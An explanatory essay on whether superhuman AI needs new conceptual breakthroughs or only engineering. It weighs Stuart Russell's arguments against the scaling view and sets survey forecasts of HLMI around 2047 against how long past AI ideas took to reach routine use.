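# Does superhuman AI need new conceptual breakthroughs, and what do mid-century survey forecasts rest on?

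## The two questions and the terms they turn on

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A chess engine that beats every human does not qualify, because it can only play chess. No superhuman AI exists yet, and researchers disagree about what building it would take.

Some researchers think the field still lacks several basic ideas, which must be found and put into practice. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, thought it "overly optimistic" to suppose that more data or computing power ("compute") would be enough, and held that nobody can predict when the missing breakthroughs will come. Others expect known methods to produce superhuman AI with more compute, more data and a great deal of engineering. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), leaves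 open whether scale is enough. It adds that millions of fast copies of a human-level system would already look like a step beyond humans, so the harder problem may be sustaining growth for long enough.

The other question is why survey forecasts point to the middle of the century. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their pooled answers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Linking that date to missing ideas requires separate evidence. Some respondents may have reasoned that several breakthroughs are missing and that each takes a decade or so, but a person can name a year without counting breakthroughs, and the wording of a question shifts the answers a good deal.

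### Superhuman AI, AGI, HLMI and FAOL

AGI, artificial general intelligence, has the loosest meaning of the four terms. From here on it means AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, which is close to how Genewein and colleagues use it. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), instead describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a well-educated adult as the standard and score ten mental abilities, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

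Part of the confusion comes from treating a system's breadth and its level of ability as one thing. Musser separates them in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

The survey terms are stricter. As Grace and colleagues define it, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines working without human help can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives once they can do the same for every occupation. Both terms describe what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

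| Term | What machines must be able to do | Must they wire a house? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Roughly match people on most cognitive tasks | No |
| Superhuman AI | Outperform people on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| FAOL | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes, because electricians do it for a living |

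Installing the electrical wiring in a new home is one of the 39 separate tasks in the survey by Grace and colleagues. A system with no hands could plan the circuits better than any engineer and spot faults better than any inspector. It would count as superhuman AI in this respect, but not as HLMI, because it couldn't install the wiring. A robot electrician that did better work than a human at twice the price wouldn't count as HLMI either, because HLMI must also do the work more cheaply. A median date for HLMI is therefore not a median date for superhuman AI, and anyone who expects robotics to lag should expect HLMI to come later than superhuman AI.

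The researchers put FAOL decades later than HLMI, although the two look almost identical. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation remains.

"Superintelligence" often means something higher than any of these. Genewein and colleagues reserve it for a system that beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

### What a median forecast is

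A forecaster who does not know when something will happen can assign a probability to each year. Adding these probabilities up from today gives a curve that starts near zero and rises, reaching perhaps 10% by one date and 50% by a much later one. The median forecast is the year in which the curve crosses 50%.

Grace and colleagues collected three points on such a curve from each respondent. Half the respondents gave the probability of arrival by certain years (the fixed-years question), and half gave the years in which they thought that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities question). The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Respondents answered on the condition, stated in the question, that science continues without major disruption.

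Half of the pooled probability lies after 2047, so it is not the year in which researchers expect HLMI to arrive. An averaged curve also may not describe anybody's opinion. If half of a group were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2035 and the other half gave it no chance before 2080, the average would stay at 50% from 2035 to 2080. The median could be any year in that period, even though nobody in the group expects HLMI to arrive then.

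### How current systems are made

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Nearly all leading models use the transformer, a network design from 2017 in which each position in a text can draw directly on every earlier one. Developers build these models in stages.

In pretraining, the network predicts each next word or fragment of a word in an enormous body of human-made text. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The error falls fairly smoothly as developers add parameters, text and compute. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that decline.

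Pretraining produces a model that imitates text well. To make it solve problems, developers train it further, first on examples of instructions followed well and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, the attempts are scored, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score highly more likely. When a program can do the scoring, by comparing a number with the known answer or by running the code, no human has to judge each attempt. Training of this kind produces reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before they answer. According to Genewein and colleagues, over the past year the later stages of training have started to use as much compute as pretraining, or more.

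After training, the model's parameters are fixed. In use, the model can reason for longer, look things up and call tools such as a code interpreter. It works as an agent when it runs in a loop, where it acts, receives the result and acts again. Information it gains during a job stays in its working text or saved notes and does not change the parameters. Developers are still trying to add continual learning, which means lasting learning from experience after deployment without full retraining.

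### Where AI stands in late 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

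AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that the field has never agreed on a test that could settle this, and it reports Astra's scores. Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, it got 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. That month OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that a stronger, unreleased model produced the proof and that Astra then formalized and verified it.

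Results on practical work are more mixed. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that the models are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models can complete tasks of about a working week and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, but that they do worse than people where the work calls for judgment and has no checkable answer. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met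 the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### Breakthrough or engineering: three hard cases

A conceptual breakthrough is a new core idea that makes possible what more effort on existing methods could not feasibly have achieved. Incremental engineering is improvement by enlarging, tuning and combining known methods. The distinction is less clear when applied to actual advances.

The transformer has as strong a claim as anything in recent AI to be called a breakthrough. Its contribution can be measured as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only C/f(C), the new method's gain is f(C). Researchers call such reductions in compute from better methods algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates the transformer's gain at about sevenfold. Language-model methods as a whole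 became some 20,000 times more efficient over nine years. Because gains multiply, their shares of the total are compared using logarithms, and log 7 / log 20,000 is about 0.2. The transformer therefore accounts for about a fifth of the total, or nearly two years of ordinary progress, which is useful but hardly revolutionary.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, got a very different answer because they let f vary with C. They trained small transformers alongside small LSTMs, the leading older design, which reads a text one word at a time and carries a running memory. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a lax error target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. When the team extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the gain from moving to transformers was 352-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is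 72% of the 3,360-fold total gain they could account for. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the exact figure deserves little trust. It is more believable that the advantage of transformers grows with scale, until they are close to necessary for large training runs.

Even then, the answer depends heavily on what counts as a "feasible cost". Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a factor of 352 is a little over four years of growth. The measurements don't show whether the field would have arrived at the same place four years later without the transformer, or whether people would have stopped paying for LSTMs before then.

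Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is harder to classify, because it can accurately be described as a new technology, a combination of existing ones, or a use of new data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models reasoning as a second technology that multiplies the ability of the base model. In that account, gains from base models levelled off as scaling grew too expensive, reasoning drove much of the growth since OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, and the exponential trend ends without a further breakthrough. But reinforcement learning is decades old (Russell lists its successes at backgammon and Go), and pretrained language models already existed. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* credits all four big breakthroughs in language models to new sources of data. In those terms, the novelty was a supply of problems that a program can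 mark.

Even a training run that simply uses ten times the compute depends partly on ideas. At fourfold growth a year, compute increases tenfold in about 20 months, but the developer still has to decide how to divide it between a larger model and more training text. Scaling laws from 2020 recommended about five and a half times the parameters and less than twice the text. The "Chinchilla" results of 2022 showed that the two should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction was worth a 3.7-fold increase in compute by 2023, or almost a year of growth, and it required only a better fit to a curve. The transformer's lead over the LSTM also widens with compute, so part of the apparent gain from a bigger run comes from an idea introduced in 2017.

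Where the line falls therefore depends on how finely one describes an advance. Evans (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, describes progress in broad terms and identifies discrete, dated breakthroughs, from the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 to large language models. Genewein and colleagues examine progress in more detail and attribute most efficiency gains to the accumulation of many small changes.

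People also disagree about whether ideas that nobody has had yet would count as breakthroughs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a camp that believes AGI requires "major scientific breakthroughs of uncertain nature". Genewein and colleagues also report a fairly broad consensus that today's recipe is insufficient for AGI, but they class the additions they expect, including continual learning, as "evolutions" of the current paradigm. Russell lists the cumulative use of knowledge in learning as an area that needs conceptual breakthroughs. If someone found a working method for continual learning, both sides could see it as confirming their view.

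From here on, an advance counts as a conceptual breakthrough only if its core idea was new and known methods could not have achieved the same result at feasible cost. The transformer qualifies at the scale of present models. A tenfold larger training run is engineering, and so is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, because it combined known parts, although its effects were unusually large. Counting it as a breakthrough would add one to the number of past breakthroughs and mean expecting the next one somewhat sooner. An idea's time to absorb is the number of years between its publication and its routine use in the strongest systems.

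## The arguments for missing breakthroughs and for engineering

Stuart Russell set out the case for missing breakthroughs in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and he has repeated it in essays and interviews up to February 2026. His argument has four premises: computers are already fast enough for human-level AI, AI systems lack certain abilities that people have, each of those abilities needs a new idea, and nobody can schedule a new idea. The argument depends most on the third premise, and people who expect engineering to be enough mostly attack that one.

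### Hardware and the missing abilities

In an interview for Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, Russell said he thought computers already had the capacity for superintelligence, but that "we don't know how to program them properly". He dismisses forecasts that extrapolate machine speeds to predict the year when computers will outdo the whole human race, because a faster machine with the wrong algorithm gets to the wrong answer sooner.

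He does think hardware contributed. Between about 2010 and 2012, convolutional neural networks, a design suited to images, began to deliver large gains even though they took weeks to train. Companies then built chips to speed them up. In his view, a promising algorithm attracts money for hardware, which then makes the algorithm worth using.

Compute is clearly scarce with today's methods, but Russell's claim that hardware is sufficient assumes a better algorithm that nobody has yet. The evidence that one could exist is the human brain. He told Carnegie Council in 2020 that a child can learn what a giraffe is from one picture in a book and doesn't need two million. This is good evidence that far more efficient learning is possible, but weaker evidence that existing chips could do it. If they could, the right idea might take effect very quickly, because nobody would have to build new data centres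 first.

Russell gave his list of missing abilities most exactly in getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*:

- real, rather than superficial, understanding of human language
- managing one's own thinking, so that effort goes into thoughts that help with the task
- cumulative learning of concepts and theories, so that existing knowledge makes new things easier to learn
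- reasoning and planning over long time scales

He expected language to come first. In 2020 he said researchers had figured out vision in the previous decade and would figure out language, imperfectly, in this one. In 2022 he still called the language systems of the time brittle.

The word "real" in the first item matters because Russell distrusts high scores. Image classifiers reached 98% on the standard ImageNet test, on which people score about 95% after weeks of practice. Researchers at MIT found that in many cases a classifier did just as well when it saw only a few pixels around the edge of the picture and none of the object. It had learned which backgrounds go with which objects. This makes the second premise hard to test, since a system can pass a test of an ability without having it.

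Russell ranks long-range planning as the most important of the four. The Go program AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of small decisions about how to move muscles. People manage by planning at many levels at once, from small turns of the steering wheel to a whole career.

Planning at several levels greatly reduces the number of sequences an agent has to consider. Suppose an agent has ten options at every step. A plan of 60 steps is one of 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, which is far too many to check one by one. For a plan of ten million steps, the number of possible sequences is a one followed by ten million zeros. If the agent instead plans at seven levels, with each step standing for ten steps at the level below, a ten-step plan at the top level covers ten million steps. Before it acts, the agent needs only one ten-step plan at each level, so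 it has about 7 × 10¹⁰ sequences to check, which a computer can do. This reduction depends entirely on having useful levels. People invent them without noticing, but Russell argues that machines mostly can't.

### Why each ability would need an idea

Russell defends the third premise by arguing that learning from examples doesn't prepare a system for situations the examples don't cover. A taxi driver who works eight hours a day for ten years spends about 100 million seconds driving, and a good one makes no serious mistake in that time. To match that, a self-driving car has to cope with situations that nobody has recorded. A person copes by knowing what a good outcome is and what the pedals do, and using that knowledge to work out how to act. Russell told Carnegie Council that a system trained only to match inputs to outputs lacks both kinds of knowledge, so he didn't expect more training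 data to be enough.

This is a sound objection to pure imitation. It applies less clearly to systems that also learn by trial and error, as reasoning models do, because they can practise on situations no person has demonstrated.

Russell told Aventine that human-level AI might need half a dozen conceptual breakthroughs: the four or five in his book and one or two that he hasn't thought of. He added that it could need ten, but he doesn't think it needs a hundred or a thousand. By the same standard, he counts between 12 and 20 breakthroughs in AI so far.

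He made the estimate by counting abilities, which more or less assumes that each needs one new idea. Some ideas might serve more than one ability, which would lower the count. For example, a method for breaking a job into parts might improve both planning and the management of one's own thinking. The count would rise if an ability needed several ideas. He also made it fairly plain that his allowance for breakthroughs he hasn't thought of is a guess.

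His target is also lower than superhuman AI, because he was asking when people would lose the ability to control a system. The system he described "might not exceed human capabilities along every avenue", but its speed and access to data would make up for the gaps. He pointed out that chimpanzees have better short-term memories than humans, but that this hasn't helped them. Superhuman AI would need at least as many breakthroughs as he counted.

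### Scheduling an idea

Russell uses a 1977 remark by John McCarthy, a founder of the field, for the fourth premise. McCarthy said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years. Russell wrote in 2022 that this was still true.

The order of McCarthy's requirements matters more than the numbers. He expected large-scale engineering to be of little use until the ideas existed. The industry has gone ahead with it anyway. Russell puts current investment at about 50 times the Manhattan Project, which is about 170 times the engineering McCarthy asked for. Either this investment is premature, as Russell believes, or McCarthy had the order wrong and large-scale engineering is one of the ways researchers find out what works.

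Russell's favourite illustration comes from nuclear physics. Physicists had known since Einstein's work of 1905 that atoms hold enormous energy, but most thought nobody would ever release it. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said anyone who expected to do so was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron could break up a nucleus and release more neutrons, those could break up further nuclei, and so on.

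The story shows that a leading expert can be wrong about what is impossible, and that the missing idea can arrive the day after he says so, but not that the technology soon follows. None of the elements Szilard tried behaved as he needed. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann unexpectedly discovered the splitting of uranium in December 1938. The first reactor ran in December 1942, more than nine years after Szilard's walk, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945 after an immense wartime effort.

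On the evening of 12 September 1933, a physicist counting the breakthroughs still needed for nuclear power would probably have said there were none. The most important one, the discovery of fission, was still to come, and nobody had predicted it. This is a reason to be cautious about estimates that AI needs five or ten more. Russell also chose an example that favours the optimists. Fusion is a less favourable one, because physicists worked out how it powers the stars in the late 1930s and no power station runs on it yet.

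The two cases also differ in that AI developers already have systems that improve with size, whereas in 1933 nobody had a small chain reaction that got better as it grew. That improvement is the main reason some of them think superhuman AI needs no conceptual breakthrough like Szilard's.

If breakthroughs are unpredictable, they are as likely to come surprisingly early as surprisingly late. Russell accepts this, and has said that human-level AI still needs several breakthroughs and that they could happen overnight. His argument supports wide uncertainty about the date, but does not by itself support a late one.

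### Circuits against programs

In February 2026 Russell restated the case in more technical terms on the AI Futures podcast, which Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026) summarises. He argued that since 2012 researchers have concentrated almost entirely on training circuits, meaning networks in which training adjusts the strength of the connections, although programs are "massively more expressive and capable than circuits". He said developers have hidden this weakness by scaling, using, for example, a hundred times more data or a million times more compute. He compared this to enlarging a steam generator the size of a living room until it can power a city. Infinity Compliance's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble* quotes him saying he had "never really bought into this scaling argument".

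For example, a short program can add two numbers of any length because it contains a loop: add a pair of digits, carry if necessary, and move one place to the left. A circuit has no loop, and a signal passes through its fixed number of parts only once, so a circuit that adds ten-digit numbers can't add eleven-digit numbers until someone enlarges it. A network that has to learn addition as a circuit may in effect learn the same rule again for every position.

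This is a fair description of one pass through a transformer, which has a fixed number of layers. But a language model runs in a loop, making a new pass for every fragment of text it writes, and each pass can draw on what it has already written. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer with enough written intermediate steps can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. Without those steps, it can solve far fewer. Models can also write programs and run them. So as a claim about what present systems can express, Russell's argument mostly fails for reasoning models.

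The remaining argument is that a system capable of running the right program may still not find it during training, or may find it only after an enormous number of examples. Russell said in February that people learn from four or five examples what AI systems might need four or five billion to learn. His figures vary (in 2020 he gave one or two examples for people and thousands or millions for AI systems), but few researchers deny that the gap is large.

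The comparison is somewhat unfair to machines. A child who first sees a giraffe in a picture book has already spent years looking at animals, with a visual system that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. A pretrained language model can also often learn a new pattern from a few examples in its instructions, but it can't keep what it has learned because its parameters don't change during use. The gap is therefore close to the third item on Russell's list, cumulative learning.

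In 2022 Russell also thought it likely that within a decade the field would turn away from end-to-end deep learning, in which one network learns the whole path from raw input to output. He expected a return to modular systems built on logic and probability, with deep learning handling raw perception, but admitted that few agreed. This shift hasn't happened so far, although the decade has years to run. Today's agents do combine networks with programs, but the roles are reversed, since the network makes the decisions and calls programs as tools.

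### The case for engineering

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano named the opposing view in a 2016 post called *Prosaic AI alignment*. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. In his sketch, a large neural network might reproduce the judgments a person makes in a moment. Simple machinery, such as memory and attention, would link these judgments into longer thought, and some mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning would train the whole system. Christiano called this plausible rather than certain, and he wanted to persuade safety researchers to prepare for it.

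His sketch looks like a reasoning model, which is a point in its favour. The argument itself mostly shifts the burden of proof to anyone who says that a new idea is necessary. Many techniques are known, they can be combined in a huge number of ways, and the sceptic has to explain why none of the combinations would work. That is hard to do, but the optimist is just as hard to refute, because he can always point to a combination that nobody has tried.

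In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes the same pattern in the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision research. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their systems, which helped for a while. Then progress stalled, and a more general method that could use much more computation overtook them. Sutton identifies search and learning as the two methods that kept improving with more computation.

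Applied to Russell's list, the lesson implies that an expert who designs a planning module or a theory of concepts is repeating the approach that lost in chess and speech recognition. Russell answers that modular systems needn't be hand-made. He wrote in 2022 that science is modular and precise, and that people learned it from data.

Supporters of scaling often cite the essay, but it argues only that search and learning tend to beat other methods, not that current language models are sufficient. Search and learning were themselves once new ideas. Sutton now firmly disagrees with these supporters about language models, which he puts at roughly a quarter of intelligence in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They argue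 that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they learn new ones, "totally curable".

Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at the Berkeley centre that Russell leads, gave the most direct reply to Russell in a 2019 review of *Human Compatible* in the *Alignment Newsletter*. He agreed with much of the book but could imagine powerful AI coming from learning alone, without the breakthroughs Russell lists. He thought OpenAI and DeepMind were implicitly betting on this. He also pointed to a proposal for "AI-generating algorithms", in which learning would produce the network designs, learning rules and training tasks that people now produce by hand.

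On this view, the third premise can be wrong even if Russell's list of abilities is entirely right. People can produce a system that plans without understanding how planning works, provided they have a task that rewards planning, a network large enough to hold the skill, and enough training. Evolution is a precedent, since it produced every ability on the list without any understanding, but it took hundreds of millions of years and countless animals. This shows that blind search can find these abilities, but leaves open whether repeating that search is feasible.

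Shah wrote only that he could imagine this happening. Rob Wiblin has since suggested two more specific routes while hosting *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. Training models on well-defined problems that a program can grade might also make them better at messier ones. If it doesn't, companies could pay people to read and grade long pieces of work, which by some estimates would only double the cost of a training run.

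His guest, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, explained why the untidy problems are hard. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics because a program can check every attempt. A model that learned to run a café this way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first. Ord doesn't see much of a theory of how AI becomes superhuman at work like this. Russell's third premise could therefore hold in a different form. Superhuman AI may not need separate ideas for planning or cumulative learning, but it may still need an idea for how to train a system on long jobs whose results are slow, expensive or hard to judge.

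### Where named researchers stand

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is closest to the pure engineering view. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he defended what he calls the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, which he has held since 2017. According to this hypothesis, clever techniques matter little compared with compute, data, training time and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement. His main evidence is that reinforcement learning now improves steadily with scale, as pretraining did before it. He thinks continual learning may turn out to be unnecessary, because broad training and a very long context window could do the same job.

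Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind takes a middle position. In December 2025 he said that developers should push scaling as far as it will go, since it will be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it, but he guessed that one or two more big breakthroughs would be necessary. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from the same company, lists a technological paradigm shift as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are scaling models and data, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself.

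Ord thinks there is "a pretty reasonable chance" that some major breakthroughs are still necessary. In July 2026 he said that nobody knows how much of the remaining work is hill-climbing, by which he means making small changes to the current design and keeping the ones that help. If most of it is, progress could be explosive. But in some research, people start without knowing what to change, and he sees little evidence so far that AI systems can do that kind. He is also struck by how often people have taken a problem, such as chess, Go or fluent language, to be the last obstacle when others still remained.

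Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, did as much as anyone to make scaling work, so his view carries some weight. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". His reason is that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and knows every trick, but who will probably have a worse career than a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours.

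Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, has long held that language models will not lead to human-level AI. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, systems that learn to predict what will happen in the physical world and use those predictions to plan. In his talks, he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data (about 16,000 waking hours at roughly two megabytes a second), as much as the largest language models get from text.

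François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks language models accumulate skills but have little ability to handle unfamiliar problems. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprints his complaint that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He said this in 2024, before reasoning models, and later called the first strong results from those models a real advance. His own research combines deep learning with a search for short programs, so his position is close to Russell's.

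The people who think something is missing disagree about what it is. Russell says that machines need vastly more data than a child does, while LeCun says that the child has had just as much data, of a richer kind. Russell wants systems that reason with explicit knowledge, but Sutton has spent years warning against building knowledge in. They can't all be right, so it would be a mistake to count their views as support for one theory. Perhaps none of them has identified the real gap, or perhaps there isn't one. Most of the people named here also have money at stake. Amodei and Hassabis run companies that depend on scaling, and LeCun, Sutskever and Sutton have founded companies that depend on scaling not being enough.

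### What would change their minds

Opinions in this field can change quickly. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. But Karpathy was judging how useful the agents were, which he could test by using them. It is harder to check whether a breakthrough is missing, because people can disagree about whether a new idea produced an ability even after the ability appears.

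It would be strong evidence against Russell's view if known methods produced systems with the abilities on his list, at a cost somebody was willing to pay. A high benchmark score wouldn't be enough, given what he says about ImageNet. The system would have to plan and learn in situations unlike its training, from a handful of examples. Russell has also offered a financial test. He estimates investment at about $3 trillion over 2026 to 2028 and expects the bubble to burst unless breakthroughs arrive. That would be a poor test, because investors can lose money on a technology that works, as many did with railways, and can make money on AI that is well short of human level.

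Ordinary, messy work would be a better place to look. Wiblin counts the gap between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure it so far are odd, and include simulated vending machines and a real café with an AI manager. If the gap closes as companies train models on more clean tasks, Shah's reply to Russell will look right. The case for a missing idea will become much stronger if models keep passing every clean test but still can't run the café.

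Someone who expects engineering to suffice should start to doubt it if compute keeps growing and the gaps remain. Ord says that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by 2030 or 2035, that would suggest something more than scaling is necessary. But he also expects compute growth to slow from about 2030, as companies reach their spending limits and chipmakers run out of existing capacity to switch to AI. If extremely powerful AI hasn't arrived by 2035, either a missing idea or a shortage of chips could be the reason, so the result might not settle the disagreement.

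## How long past ideas in AI took to be absorbed

If superhuman AI needs new ideas, developers will have to find them and then get each one working in their strongest systems. In the past, that second step has taken from one to 25 years. The table gives the dates for six ideas behind today's models.

| Idea | Publication | Routine use in the strongest systems | Lag | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
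| Backpropagation | 1986 | Image recognition, 2012 | 26 years | Too little labelled data and computing power |
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | 1989 | Image recognition, 2012 | 23 years | The same |
| Long short-term memory (LSTM) | 1997 | Speech recognition, 2015; translation, 2016 | 18–19 years | Computing power and supporting techniques |
| Attention | 2014 | Translation, 2016 | 2 years | Engineering |
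| Transformer | 2017 | Language models, 2018–2019 | 1–2 years | Engineering |
| Step-by-step prompting | 2022 | Reasoning models, 2024–2025 | About 3 years | A way to train the skill by reinforcement learning |

### Backpropagation and the 2012 ImageNet result

Backpropagation is the method used to train nearly all neural networks. It compares a network's output with the correct one, then works backwards through the layers and adjusts each connection to reduce the error. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) describes how David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that a network could learn several layers of features through backpropagation. Yann LeCun then applied the method to convolutional networks, which use the same small feature detectors across a whole picture and so have far fewer connections to learn. Convolutional networks became very good at reading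 handwritten digits, but on most problems neural networks couldn't consistently beat other methods.

That changed with AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Entrants had to say which of 1,000 kinds of object a photograph showed. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of the test pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. In a prologue they later added to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the three explain that this hadn't happened in the 1980s because deep networks needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

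Until shortly before Krizhevsky trained his network, collections of labelled images held tens of thousands of pictures. Fei-Fei Li's team at Stanford completed ImageNet in 2009, and the contest used 1.2 million of its images. Krizhevsky trained the network in five or six days on two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. Going by peak speeds, those cards were about 1,600 times as fast as a Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of 1986. The same training run, started on a Cray-2 that year, would have taken about 24 years and finished around 2010.

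Newer techniques helped too. A simpler type of artificial neuron made training several times faster. Dropout, which randomly switches off half the units in a layer during training, stopped the network from memorising its examples. AlexNet combined a 26-year-old idea with dropout, which Hinton's group had introduced only a few months earlier.

People were also slow to take notice. The leading computer vision conference once rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks. But prejudice can't directly explain much of the delay. Nvidia released CUDA, the software that opened its graphics chips to general computing, in 2007, and ImageNet was ready in 2009, 23 years into the 26-year delay. Prejudice may have had a larger indirect effect, since a field that believed in learning from examples would probably have collected them sooner. Li started ImageNet against conventional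 wisdom, and it got little attention for its first couple of years, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

### From LSTM to reasoning models

Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time. Before LSTM, their training signal faded over long stretches, so they couldn't learn how a word depended on one much earlier. The 1997 LSTM design fixed this with a protected memory and learned gates that control what enters and leaves it. *Long Short-Term Memory dramatically improves Google Voice etc* (2015) lists two later additions used in Google's speech systems. Forget gates (1999) let the network clear its memory, and connectionist temporal classification (2006) let it learn from a recording and a transcript without anyone marking where each sound begins.

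So the supporting techniques took nine years, and another nine passed before Google used the full combination in its products. Cheaper computing probably explains most of the second period, because Google's speech teams adopted simpler deep networks at about the same time as the vision researchers did. *Google voice search* (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015) reports that deep networks replaced a 30-year-old industry standard in voice search in 2012. Even within Google, the change took years longer to reach voicemail transcription, which had used the old standard since its launch in 2009. *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* (Beaufays, 2015) describes its move to LSTM networks in 2015.

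Google Translate followed in 2016, with stacked LSTMs joined by attention. Researchers in Montreal had proposed attention two years earlier to let a translation program refer back to all the words of the original sentence. Before that, the program had to compress the whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers.

The transformer appeared in June 2017. It kept the attention mechanism of earlier models but dropped their recurrence, so during training it can process every position in a text at once, which suits graphics chips. The hardware it needed already existed. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, notes that the transformer's inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight Nvidia chips. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design within a year, and Google's BERT followed a few months later. Most of the public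 first encountered the transformer through ChatGPT, five years after publication.

In January 2022, researchers at Google reported that language models solve more problems when the examples in a prompt show the working. They found the benefit only in models with around 100 billion parameters, which had existed for less than two years. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to produce its own reasoning steps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several competitors had reasoning models within months, some of them trained with several times less compute.

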